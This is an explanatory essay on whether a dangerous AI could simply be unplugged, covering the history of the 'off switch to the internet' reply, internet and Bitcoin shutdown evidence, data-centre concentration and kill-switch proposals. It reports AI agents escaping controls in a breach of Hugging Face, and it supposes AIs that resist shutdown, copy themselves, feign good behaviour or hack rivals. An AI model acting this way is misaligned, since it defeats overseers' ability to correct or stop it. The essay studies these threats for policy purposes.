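# "Can you turn off the internet?" The reply to the claim that we could unplug a dangerous AI

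## The claim that we could unplug AI, and the history of the reply

When people hear that advanced AI might one day become dangerous, many of them make the unplug claim, which is that such an AI is no great threat because people could cut its power. Those who warn of the danger usually respond by asking where the off switch to the internet is. Others dare people to turn off Bitcoin, a digital currency that computers all over the world keep running together, with no company in charge. The point of this no-plug reply is that some systems have no single switch, and a dangerous AI could be like them.

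This exchange usually happens on stages and podcasts, where nobody defines the terms, though a few of them affect who is right. An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is physically a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Developers produce the weights once, in training, which uses a very large number of chips at the same time. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer or to act, and each copy needs far fewer chips. Cutting the power to a machine stops the copies on that machine, but the weights remain on any other disk that holds them, and someone (or, on the more worrying accounts, the AI itself) could start a new copy there.

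A distributed system runs on many machines under many owners and keeps working when some of them stop. The internet and Bitcoin are both distributed systems, although people dispute how hard either would be to turn off. A rogue AI is one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Most people who give the no-plug reply have superintelligence in mind, and at least one of them says something quite different about today's AI.

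### Who says we could unplug it

On September 2, 2026, Bev Turner of the British channel GB News asked US President Donald Trump whether guardrails existed for the worst case, in which machines that think for themselves turn against humanity. "It's going to be fine," Trump said. "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear." He said that if people did not like a robot, they would stop it. He then moved on to the economy and compared worries about AI to the old prediction that television would put the movies out of business (Roll Call, *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump*, 2026).

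The remark was offhand, and it would be a mistake to read a theory into it, but it came from a president at an awkward moment. A few weeks earlier, AI agents from OpenAI had escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026) reported that the liberal commentator David Pakman thought the answer would have been funny if the subject had been robot vacuum cleaners. Its version of the clip is slightly fuller, with a "boom" after the gear. Pakman pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, which build these systems, were asking for independent evaluations, though he allowed that this could be self-serving.

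The following week, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quoted the "little gear" line and replied to Trump that "there's no single plug to pull." The article, about the emergency brakes that AI companies are trying to build, explained that companies could turn off individual servers but that really strong AI systems run across multiple computers. Its reply didn't mention the internet or Bitcoin.

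Trump is far from the first to make the claim, and some of the others had more technical knowledge. Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM, gave a TED talk in 2016 against the fear of superintelligent AI. He argued that nobody was building an AI with control over the whole world, that such an AI would have to compete with human economies for resources, and that people could always unplug it. He made the last point as a joke, asking the audience not to tell Siri. President Barack Obama made a similar joke that year in a conversation with *Wired* and Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab. When Ito mentioned that a few people thought a general AI could arrive within ten years, Obama answered that somebody would have to stay close to the power cord and yank it out of the wall in time. He sounded more worried about narrower programs, such as one whose only job was to break into the nuclear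 codes.

All of these remarks seem to picture a machine in a known place, with a person standing near enough to stop it.

### Turing and Kaczynski

Doubts about the off switch are much older than the question about the internet. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, imagined machines that think better than people do. He supposed that people might still keep them in a subservient position, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that even then we should feel greatly humbled as a species. His remark supports the claim that we could unplug AI at least as much as it supports the critics, because he granted that the switch might work.

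Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs, came much closer to the modern reply. *The Washington Post* printed his manifesto in 1995, while he was still at large. One passage describes how people might lose control to machines without a revolt. People let machines make more of their decisions because the machines make better ones, and eventually the decisions that keep society going become too complex for humans to make. By then, Kaczynski wrote, nobody could just turn the machines off, because people would depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide."

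Both men are forerunners of the idea only. Neither asked where the off switch to the internet is.

### Bostrom's question

That wording was in use by September 2014. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), an interview about his book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was asked whether we couldn't stop an AI by pulling the plug or removing the batteries. He replied that even systems with "no independent will and no ability to plan" can be hard to switch off, and asked, "Where is the off-switch to the entire Internet?" He may well not have been the first to answer this way, since the comparison is fairly obvious.

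In this version of the reply, the internet is a lower bound on how hard it would be to switch off an AI. The internet has no goals or plans, yet it is already hard to switch off. A superintelligent agent at large would be harder still, because it could presumably anticipate the attempt and take precautions if it wanted to stay on. Bostrom had explained earlier in the same interview why it might want to. An agent built to maximize the number of paperclips would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because being switched off would mean fewer paperclips. It would not need malice or a fear of death. He also considered the problem from the side of the other great apes. If they felt that humans were encroaching on their territory, he asked, couldn't they just bash our skulls in, and would a small off switch on the human neck help them much? On this view it would not, because the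 apes could not get to the switch.

In his 2015 TED talk, Bostrom used the question again for a different purpose. A comment on the web forum LessWrong, *Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, transcribes the passage. Bostrom imagined that a computer starts sticking electrodes into people's faces and somebody proposes to shut it off. He gave two answers. The first was that this is not so easy "if we've grown dependent on the system", and he asked where the off switch to the internet is. The second was that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to flick the off switch to humanity but never did. He said that humans do have an off switch, and mimed choking himself, but that they can anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent agent would be much better at it.

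So within about a year the internet had gone from an example of a mindless thing that is hard to stop to an example of a thing people cannot do without. The two points are compatible, but they need different evidence. People could depend on a system too much to use its off switch, and a system with no off switch, such as a computer virus, could be one that everyone wants gone.

Bostrom concluded in the talk only that people "should not be confident" that they have the matter under control. Press coverage made the claim stronger. IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom* opened with the claim that the first AI to surpass human capabilities "will be impossible to switch off", and had "no off switch" in its headline, although the quotations further down show the weaker claim. In much of the later argument about the reply, people confuse the two claims in the same way, with one side defending "we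 can't be sure" and the other attacking "we never could."

The LessWrong commenter recalled hearing Bostrom answer this way in several talks, hence the "standard" in the title. He wanted Bostrom to add that even if one group learned to contain a superintelligence safely, other people, such as terrorists, could still build a dangerous one and release it on purpose, or take less care. Another reader objected that this was a further reason to worry but didn't show that containment was a side issue. Even if only one team in the world could build such an AI, the reader wrote, building it and trying to keep it in a box would still be extremely unsafe.

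### 2023: Bitcoin and the hobbyists

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a widely read paper of June 2023, ends with a list of frequently asked questions. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. One question is whether humans, who program AIs, shouldn't be able to shut them down if they become dangerous. The paper answers that a catastrophe might unfold faster than people could react. It also makes Bostrom's point about dependence: AIs could become as essential as the internet, which has no simple off switch. It then cites Bitcoin and illegal websites as things that authorities cannot permanently shut down because many people are invested in keeping them going, and suggests that AIs might acquire a user base, or even a fan base, that resists any attempt to restrict them. The comparison is based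 on Bitcoin's supporters and hardly involves its engineering.

The unplug claim came up the same month on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in the episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). The host, Spencer Greenberg, put it to Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, as the first thing he hears from people new to the topic. Leahy found the question funny because his answer had changed, and he gave both the old answer and the new one.

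The answer Leahy called "old school" uses the same reasoning as the paperclip example. Someone tells a robot to fetch coffee as fast as possible, and it goes through the wall and over the cats. When the owner reaches for the off button, the robot works out that no coffee will arrive if the button is pressed, so it stops the owner from pressing it. Leahy stressed that this takes only a goal and the ability to compare outcomes, not consciousness or a will to live.

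Leahy's "new school" answer was that people would not press the button. Companies' stock valuations depend on deploying these systems widely, millions of people use them, and businesses are building them into their infrastructure. Hobbyists around the world run open-weight models, which anyone may download, on their own hardware. There would be "no shut-off button". Leahy was speaking a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, when enthusiasts were using AutoGPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop so that it sets itself sub-goals and acts on them. He said people used to argue that no one would be silly enough to connect an AI to the internet.

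Greenberg added that if the systems really are dangerous, the problem remains when 90% of companies put in a shut-off button and 10% do not. Leahy agreed, and said that even this scenario assumed somebody would notice that something was wrong.

In this answer, Leahy had in mind the same picture as in the comparisons with the internet and Bitcoin, of something spread over too many machines and owners to turn off, but he did not make those comparisons. His newer answer is easier to check than the old one, a thought experiment about a robot, because it is a prediction about what companies and hobbyists will do.

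### Yampolskiy's dare

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, gives the bluntest version of the reply. In September 2025, Steven Bartlett asked him on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* why people couldn't just unplug it. Yampolskiy called the idea silly. He dared listeners to turn off a computer virus, and then the Bitcoin network, and said he would wait. He said they couldn't, because these are distributed systems. A superintelligence would also be smarter than the people trying to turn it off, he said, so it would have made backups, predicted their moves and turned them off first. The dare is an argument about machines and their owners, and the rest is Bostrom's argument about an intelligent adversary. Yampolskiy combined the two in a few seconds, which is probably why the clip is both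 effective and hard to argue with.

On the podcast *Triggernometry* in April 2026, he used an animal comparison instead of Bitcoin, with squirrels in place of Bostrom's chimpanzees (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). Squirrels know nothing of guns or traps, so they could not even describe how humans might kill them all, let alone control humans. He also said that AI systems are tools until they reach superhuman levels, and that until then "You can come in, shut it down, change software". After that it becomes "a lot harder." He therefore agrees with the people he calls silly that present-day AI can be shut down.

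On September 1, 2026, the day before Trump's interview, Yampolskiy told Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification that confinement, or running dangerous software in a sealed virtual environment, was worth doing because it gains time. Developers used to test a system before deciding whether to release it, but he worried that a sufficiently capable system could already be dangerous during the test. By the time anyone looks, he said, "Maybe it's already gone." He took the Hugging Face incident as confirmation of what he had published in 2012 about AI escaping from confinement. However, the incident is mainly evidence about escaping confinement, which is different from surviving a determined shutdown.

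People have thus used the question "Can you turn off the internet?" to make three arguments. The first is that there is no single switch, because the system runs in many places under many owners. The second is that switching it off would do too much harm, because people depend on it or have money in it. The third is that an opponent that plans ahead would anticipate the attempt. Speakers seldom say which argument they mean, and a reply to one may not address the others.

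## The case that there is no single plug

Any of the three arguments could be right while the other two are wrong, because each has its own premises.

The argument from distribution assumes a distributed system whose owners answer to several governments, so nobody can stop all of it with one act. People would have to find every part and then deal with each one. *Un-unpluggability*, a LessWrong post about what makes systems hard to switch off, treats these as separate difficulties. A system that copies itself is even harder to stop, because it can replace the parts that people remove.

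According to the argument from dependence, even if a switch exists, using it would destroy things people value, and those who stand to lose have enough influence to block or delay the decision. Banks that are "too big to fail" are a familiar example. The LessWrong post questions who "we" are in the claim that we could unplug a dangerous AI, since some people depend on the system for their livelihood or comfort and so have a reason to resist. It compares the problem to climate policy, where people struggle to agree even though the case is relatively clear, and suggests that agreement would be harder when the danger itself is in doubt.

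The argument from a capable opponent needs more assumptions about the AI. The AI must have an aim that a shutdown would frustrate, see the shutdown coming, and be able to counter it before people act. For example, it might behave well until it no longer needs to, or copy itself to machines that nobody is watching. If these assumptions hold, the number of machines it starts on hardly matters. Even an AI in a single building could be impossible to stop in practice if nobody sees a reason to stop it until copies are running elsewhere.

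The post came out of a visit to the British Foreign Office, where officials had asked whether people could just unplug an AI that got too dangerous. It lists six properties that make this hard: redundancy, dependence, speed, going unnoticed, the ability to fight back, and growth or self-copying. Enough of any one of them would make an AI hard to unplug. Several require no scheming by the AI. Software engineers consider a single point of failure a serious design fault and already plan for someone pulling out a machine's power cable, so AI companies will make their services hard to interrupt simply by doing their jobs well. According to the post, dependence, including emotional attachment to AI "friends", is likely to cause trouble soonest, while concealment and self-copying will probably come mostly from later systems that understand their own situation.

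The internet and Bitcoin don't plan anything, so they can illustrate only how distribution and people's dependence make a system hard to stop. Bostrom's use of the internet as a lower bound on how hard an AI would be to stop therefore works only if the AI is also widespread or indispensable. Cleverness alone doesn't make a program on one computer harder to stop than the internet. The comparison also assumes that the internet is hard to turn off, and there is a fair amount of evidence about that.

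### Turning off the whole internet

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the American policy research organization RAND, asked what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world, or was about to, and that threatened people on a catastrophic scale. He considered only options that the country could carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect, which excluded local measures such as cutting the power to data centres. One option was to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI could no longer spread or coordinate. He examined three ways of doing this and found serious problems with each.

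The internet consists of about 200,000 networks, each controlled by a single organization. Every network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and traffic follows these announcements. Some very large backbone providers connect the rest. If these providers all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, but no government controls them all. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes a full list. Monitoring systems would also detect a disruption that large and probably start to reverse it automatically.

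Disabling the domain name system would not stop machines from reaching one another. The system translates the names people type into the numerical addresses machines use, and machines could still use those addresses directly. Vermeer thought it might be a more tractable target because it looks more centralized. It has 13 root servers run by 12 operators, nine of them headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 instances around the world, and many other servers keep copies of the records they need. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would keep working for about a day. Vermeer called the system "a solution to a human problem", and an AI might not need the names at all.

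That leaves the physical connections, which include more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. A handful of the exchange points carry far more than their share of the traffic, so losing them would slow the internet badly and might isolate some regions. But traffic would continue over satellites, connections within countries and the private cables of large technology companies. Disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government. Vermeer judged this physically impossible to do in time to help.

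A successful shutdown would do grave harm, because finance, traffic control, public safety, industrial plants and armed forces all use the internet. It would also leave the AI running on every machine it had already reached. Vermeer writes that the strategy "would contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI". People would then have to hunt down the copies without the internet to help them coordinate.

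All this supports the no-plug reply, but less strongly than it seems to. Vermeer granted that the routing and domain-name methods "may represent feasible approaches to shutting down the global Internet, at least temporarily". He doubts them in large part because the AI might find its own routes through smaller networks or do without domain names, which is the argument from a capable opponent. Without such an opponent, the internet might be easier to turn off for a day or a week than Bostrom's question suggests.

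Vermeer's analysis is also limited by its assumption that one country acts alone and in a hurry. Given that assumption, it is not very surprising that he found the country would control too little. He said that other options could be open if governments had planned together before the crisis, and he presented the analysis as preliminary.

### Turning off a country

Governments have turned off large parts of the internet many times. In January 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government had the country's internet providers cut their connections, and most of Egypt stayed offline for about five days.

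Iran has gone much further. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measured two national shutdowns in 2026. The first lasted from January 8 to January 25, during mass protests, and the second from March 1 to May 26, during the war with the United States and Israel. The study gives the second shutdown's length as 86 days, while DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) gives 88. Well before it ended, SBS (2026) reported that a global monitoring group had already called it the longest national outage on record in any country.

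At the start of the year, scans of the internet found about 935,000 visible machines in Iran. At the low point of the second shutdown, they found about 10,000, or about 1%, and only a third of those were still responding on the worst day. Iran could do this because its operators depend on the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company's central gateway for foreign connections. The gateway silently discarded traffic while 80% to 88% of the country's address blocks remained announced to the world, much as in normal times. Separately managed networks went offline at almost the same time, and in May they came back in a single coordinated step.

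This is about as close to an off switch as a large country could have. But Iran had prepared for it by developing, besides the central gateway, a domestic network that could keep government and critical services running without the outside world. A country whose providers have many independent links abroad has no single gateway to close. Even in Iran, earlier shutdowns were less complete. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) reports that international traffic fell by about 90% in June 2025, but millions of people kept partial access with the help of internet freedom groups.

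Iran's blackout complicates the argument from dependence. DW reported that it destroyed many small businesses, including those of women in small towns and villages who sold dried fruit, clothing and food online, yet the government kept it going for almost three months. Most of the losses fell on people who did not make the decision. The authorities did approve a paid service called "Internet Pro" during the blackout for selected groups such as technology companies and vetted merchants, which suggests that there was a limit to what they were willing to lose. Whoever controls the switch decides whether the losses are too great, and a government that fears for its survival will evidently accept a lot of damage.

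Smaller cuts are common. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that the digital rights group Access Now and its partners documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, a record. The figure includes regional cuts and blocks on particular platforms, and Myanmar and India account for just over half of it, so it is a poor guide to how often whole countries go offline. But it does show that governments know how to cut access and are getting more practice. They are also closing the gap left by satellite internet, with 14 cuts to it in 2025, up from four in 2024, by Access Now's count.

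None of these shutdowns came close to stopping the whole internet, and none was meant to. A national cut stops traffic at the border. In March 2026, a rogue AI on a server in Tehran would have been cut off from its copies abroad, but it could have kept operating over the domestic network, and the copies would have lost access only to Iran. Isolating every copy would have required governments that rarely agree to act at about the same time.

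### Bitcoin and the Chinese ban

Bitcoin has no territory or gateway, and one powerful government tried to drive it out. The currency runs on two kinds of computer, called miners and nodes. Miners are specialized machines that compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger, and their owners earn new bitcoins when they win. Nodes, which can be quite ordinary computers, check the miners' work and pass it on.

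In 2019, 74% of the computing power used to mine Bitcoin was in East Asia, mainly in China. The Chinese government cracked down on mining in the spring and summer of 2021, and Bitcoin's total computing power roughly halved between mid-May and early July. By December it had roughly recovered, because miners had moved machines abroad and others had expanded. Payments continued throughout, though they were slower for a few weeks until the software, which regularly adjusts the difficulty of mining to the available computing power, made mining easier.

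By 2022, after China's ban, North America had 44% of Bitcoin mining, according to figures collected in *Bitcoin Under Stress* (Wu and Neumueller, 2026). For 2025, the paper gives North America 36%, Russia 16% and China 14%. The 2025 figures come from a different data set, so small changes mean little, but China still had a substantial share four years after a national ban. The ban sharply reduced mining in China but did not end it, and it had no lasting effect on the network. This is good evidence that a single government cannot turn off Bitcoin, even if most of the machines are on its soil. It does not show what would happen if China, the United States and Russia banned mining in the same year, which nobody has tried.

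Wu and Neumueller compared eleven years of network records with 68 verified faults in undersea cables, and found that 87% of the faults affected fewer than 5% of the nodes. They also built a model of the network and removed cables from it at random. Depending on the year, between 72% and 92% of the cables between countries had to fail before more than a tenth of the nodes lost contact.

An attacker who chooses the targets needs to remove much less. Removing the most important cables first lowered the share of cables required to 20%. Attacking the companies that host the most nodes, including Amazon and Google, required removing only 5% of the network's routing capacity. Wu and Neumueller compare that second case to coordinated action by regulators. It is probably the more realistic one, since a government that wanted to get rid of Bitcoin would write to hosting companies before it cut cables.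 But all these figures are for disconnecting a tenth of the nodes, which would damage the network but not shut it down.

The model also covers only nodes whose location is visible. By 2025, about 64% of the nodes that Wu and Neumueller counted used Tor, which hides a computer's location by passing its traffic through a chain of relays. Hardly any did before 2019. Wu and Neumueller conclude that most of the network would survive the loss of every visible node. This may be a little optimistic, since some of the hidden nodes could be in the same companies' data centres, and Tor is designed so that nobody can tell how many.

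The growth of Tor came mostly during and after 2021, the year of the Chinese ban, and Wu and Neumueller take it as a sign that Bitcoin's users moved, without anyone directing them, towards infrastructure that is harder to censor. The timing is at best weak evidence for this. If they are right, the distinction between a mindless system and an opponent that plans is slightly less clear, because Bitcoin's users can anticipate a shutdown even though Bitcoin itself cannot. An AI with the kind of fan base that Hendrycks and his colleagues imagined would have some of the same protection even before it could plan for itself.

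### Computer viruses

Yampolskiy's other example, the computer virus, survives even though hardly anyone depends on it or wants to keep it. It lasts because it copies itself and many machines are neglected. Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in 2008, was still turning up a decade later, although a group of companies had long since blocked most of the web addresses its makers could have used to send it orders. The companies had contained the worm without eradicating it, much as Vermeer expects for a rogue AI after an internet shutdown. However, a virus is a small program that almost any computer can run.

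*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes situations in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". Nearly all of these cases are of the first kind. Governments can cut such systems back within their own borders if they accept the consequences, and some have accepted very serious ones. Stopping the systems everywhere is much harder, mainly because many governments and companies would have to act together, which nobody has yet attempted. Whether AI is a system of this kind depends a good deal on what hardware it needs.

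## The case that AI does have a plug: data centres, chips and power

The internet is a set of agreements among many thousands of networks, and Bitcoin's inventor designed it to run on anyone's machine. A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, is physically very different from both. Its weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto scarce, expensive chips that need a lot of power and cooling. Most of these chips are in big buildings with known owners and addresses. Someone who makes the unplug claim on these grounds can accept all of Vermeer's findings about the internet and still argue that AI is different.

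### What the sceptics say

The well-known sceptics mostly doubt that a computer program could kill everyone, which is a separate question from whether people could switch it off. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 LessWrong post, responds to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the *Skeptic* magazine founder Michael Shermer and the economics writer Noah Smith, and jokingly sums up the objection as "Just turn the computer off, bro". Aaronson had said he couldn't fill the gaps in a story that starts with the training of GPT-5 and ends with everyone dead. Shermer and Smith saw no plausible path from AI to extinction, and none of the three based his argument on data centres.

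Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in his response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that any machine with a tendency to preserve itself should have an off switch it cannot block. He thought this would be easy to arrange because people build the machines. They could put a device inside a robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power when it receives a signal. This is a good answer for a robot, but for an AI that can copy itself, Davis's confidence is justified only if there are few places where other copies could run.

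The LessWrong post describes how things could go wrong even so. The AI starts on a single supercomputer, advising the company that owns it. Its advice puts the company ahead, so the company keeps it secret. Meanwhile, the AI breaks into rival companies and installs copies of itself in their best systems. For much of this story people could cut the power, but nobody in a position to do it wants to. One commenter replied that the AI still needs robot factories, drones and laboratories to kill anyone, so people could keep control of those instead.

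### Who owns the chips

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Nobody can hide a building this large, and Epoch AI's open database, *AI data centers*, uses satellite images and building permits to track the sites' construction, which can take less than two years.

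Ownership of AI computing power is concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research organization, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI estimates about 16 million were in operation. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024, and that Google alone owned about a quarter.

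OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. If either developer could not or would not stop its own model, the companies that own the machines could still turn them off. A government that wanted to stop most of the world's AI would have to deal with a handful of companies, all American, whereas stopping the internet would require far more cooperation.

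Ownership of AI chips is less concentrated than it looks from the headline figure. Epoch AI's data do not cover every owner, and a significant minority of the chips went to buyers outside the groups it tracks by name. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so most of the world's AI chips were not running their models. Bitcoin mining was also very concentrated before China banned it, but Bitcoin survived the ban.

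However, the Chinese miners could move their machines abroad. Moving a gigawatt of AI chips would require finding a city's worth of electricity elsewhere, and Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a new site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Bitcoin also kept working after losing half its computing power. Whether a rogue AI could keep running after a similar loss depends on how much hardware one copy needs.

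### How much hardware one copy needs

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights file), about as many as Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 1,000 gigabytes. To run the model at a useful speed, the chips have to hold the whole file in their own fast memory. A recent high-end chip has about 190 gigabytes of it, so one copy of the model needs at least six chips. In practice it would run on a standard eight-chip server, whose 1,520 gigabytes leave room for the text the model is working on.

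At full load, a server like this draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric cars charging at home. New Carlisle has enough power for about 70,000 of them. Epoch AI's cost estimate includes $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, which works out at a little over $400,000 per server. Developers need a giant site to train a frontier model or serve millions of users, but not to run one copy.

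This still supports the unplug claim a good deal. Unlike Conficker, which could survive on any neglected office computer, a trillion-parameter model needs a machine that costs as much as a house, and somebody has to cool it and pay for its electricity. If people shut down the giant sites, a rogue AI could no longer train a successor there or run tens of thousands of copies at once. Even if a few copies survived, it would lose most of its capacity to act.

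But a surviving copy could run in many other places. The same model needs 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each, so it would take two eight-chip servers. Chips not owned by the five big American companies came to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if ownership of the working chips matched the overall split. That would be enough for nearly 300,000 copies, though the figure is rough because the unit measures speed, not memory. The AI would also have to rent or steal hardware that other people are using, or persuade someone to give it access. Copying the file over a one-gigabit connection would take a little over two hours. Engineers can also store each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of accuracy, and then three of the newer chips can hold the model.

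So the arithmetic supports the claim that people could stop AI as an industry much more than the claim that they could stop every copy of a particular model.

### People who fear AI and count on the plug

Some of the people most worried about AI have worked out the data-centre argument in the most detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, has warned for years that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Three of its researchers, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that if AI systems are confined to data centres, "shutting them down is relatively technically straightforward". They are unsure whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely to personal computers. For that case, they suggest studying measures such as turning off parts of the electrical grid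 and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

They also rate how ready each measure is. Inspecting data centres and controlling chips at the building level both get a "high", meaning there is no technological hurdle. Monitoring or restricting consumer computers gets a "low", meaning there isn't even a working prototype. An emergency response would begin by finding the hardware the AI is running on, for example through its internet address. They warn that this could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

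Even if a shutdown is "technically straightforward", it is unclear who would order it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "Off Switch" for AI, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. Barnett and Scher treat the switch as something that does not exist yet. Their open questions include whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, whether anyone has an independent backup way to shut off a data centre, and how far AI would have to spread before an off switch became infeasible. They consider persuading decision makers the hardest part. The switch would also need protection, since hackers or an AI might try to use it against other people's systems.

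MIRI has since drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would find and monitor the world's AI chips and ban the largest training runs. It argues that inspectors could check compliance because the chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in one place outside a monitored site.

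This limit is meant for training and is strict for that purpose. But 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, so a group that obeyed the rule could still run the trillion-parameter model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on running models would have to be more invasive than controls on training them, and conclude that the halt must therefore come before anyone has trained a dangerous system.

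They also expect AI to become harder to unplug as training needs fewer chips. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. If this continued, ordinary consumer computers would "eventually become dangerous", and watching data centres would no longer be enough. The proposed treaty therefore also restricts some AI research, which its drafters admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

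Dan Hendrycks, who compared AI to Bitcoin in his 2023 paper, has also built a strategy on the vulnerability of data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this arrangement, a country that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could start with covert operations that spoil a training run and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position because of the "relative ease" of such sabotage. They recommend putting AI data centres far from cities, presumably so that an attack would kill fewer people.

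Hendrycks's two positions are compatible. His Bitcoin comparison was about AI systems that many people already use and want to keep, while the deterrence strategy is mainly about projects that are still concentrated in a few places. Barnett and Scher doubt that the deterrence would stay stable. It works only while countries can see and reach each other's projects. Barnett and Scher think both conditions probably hold today, because frontier training needs many thousands of chips. Security would also have to stop terrorists from stealing a model without keeping rival governments out.

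Vermeer's paper fits this pattern, although he left local power cuts out of his analysis. He did examine exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics below. He estimated that it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse. Vermeer wrote that where authorities can identify specific targets, other responses, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region, would likely be better. He did not think this would work everywhere, and after briefly considering missile strikes on power and computing infrastructure, he concluded that they would be difficult to carry out on a global scale.

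### Chips that need a licence

Another proposal would put the switch in the chip. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that AI chips should work only with a valid operating licence, Axios reported. An authority could then stop a chip by withholding its licence. This would partly solve the problem of stolen copies, because a thief who had the weights would still need licensed chips to run them.

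The think tank says that versions of the technology already exist but need hardening against sophisticated attacks. Barnett and colleagues, however, give hardware controls of this general kind their lowest readiness rating. They may disagree mostly because they have different standards in mind, since a lock that is good enough for a consumer product could fail against a government or a very capable AI. The countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to put the mechanism in all the most advanced ones.

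A licence built into new chips would not affect the millions already in use. Manufacturers might add controls to some of these through a software update, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install it. They also argue that old chips will still matter when new ones outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

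### The AI Kill Switch Act

In June 2026, the US government caused a frontier model to go offline more or less by accident. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and the models came back.

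This is good evidence that a company can withdraw a leading model from all its customers under government pressure, even if those customers would rather keep it. It does not test whether a rogue AI could be shut down, because the models did not resist and Anthropic kept the weights.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also require them to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider milder steps too, such as slowing a model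 down or moving a service that depends on it to an earlier version.

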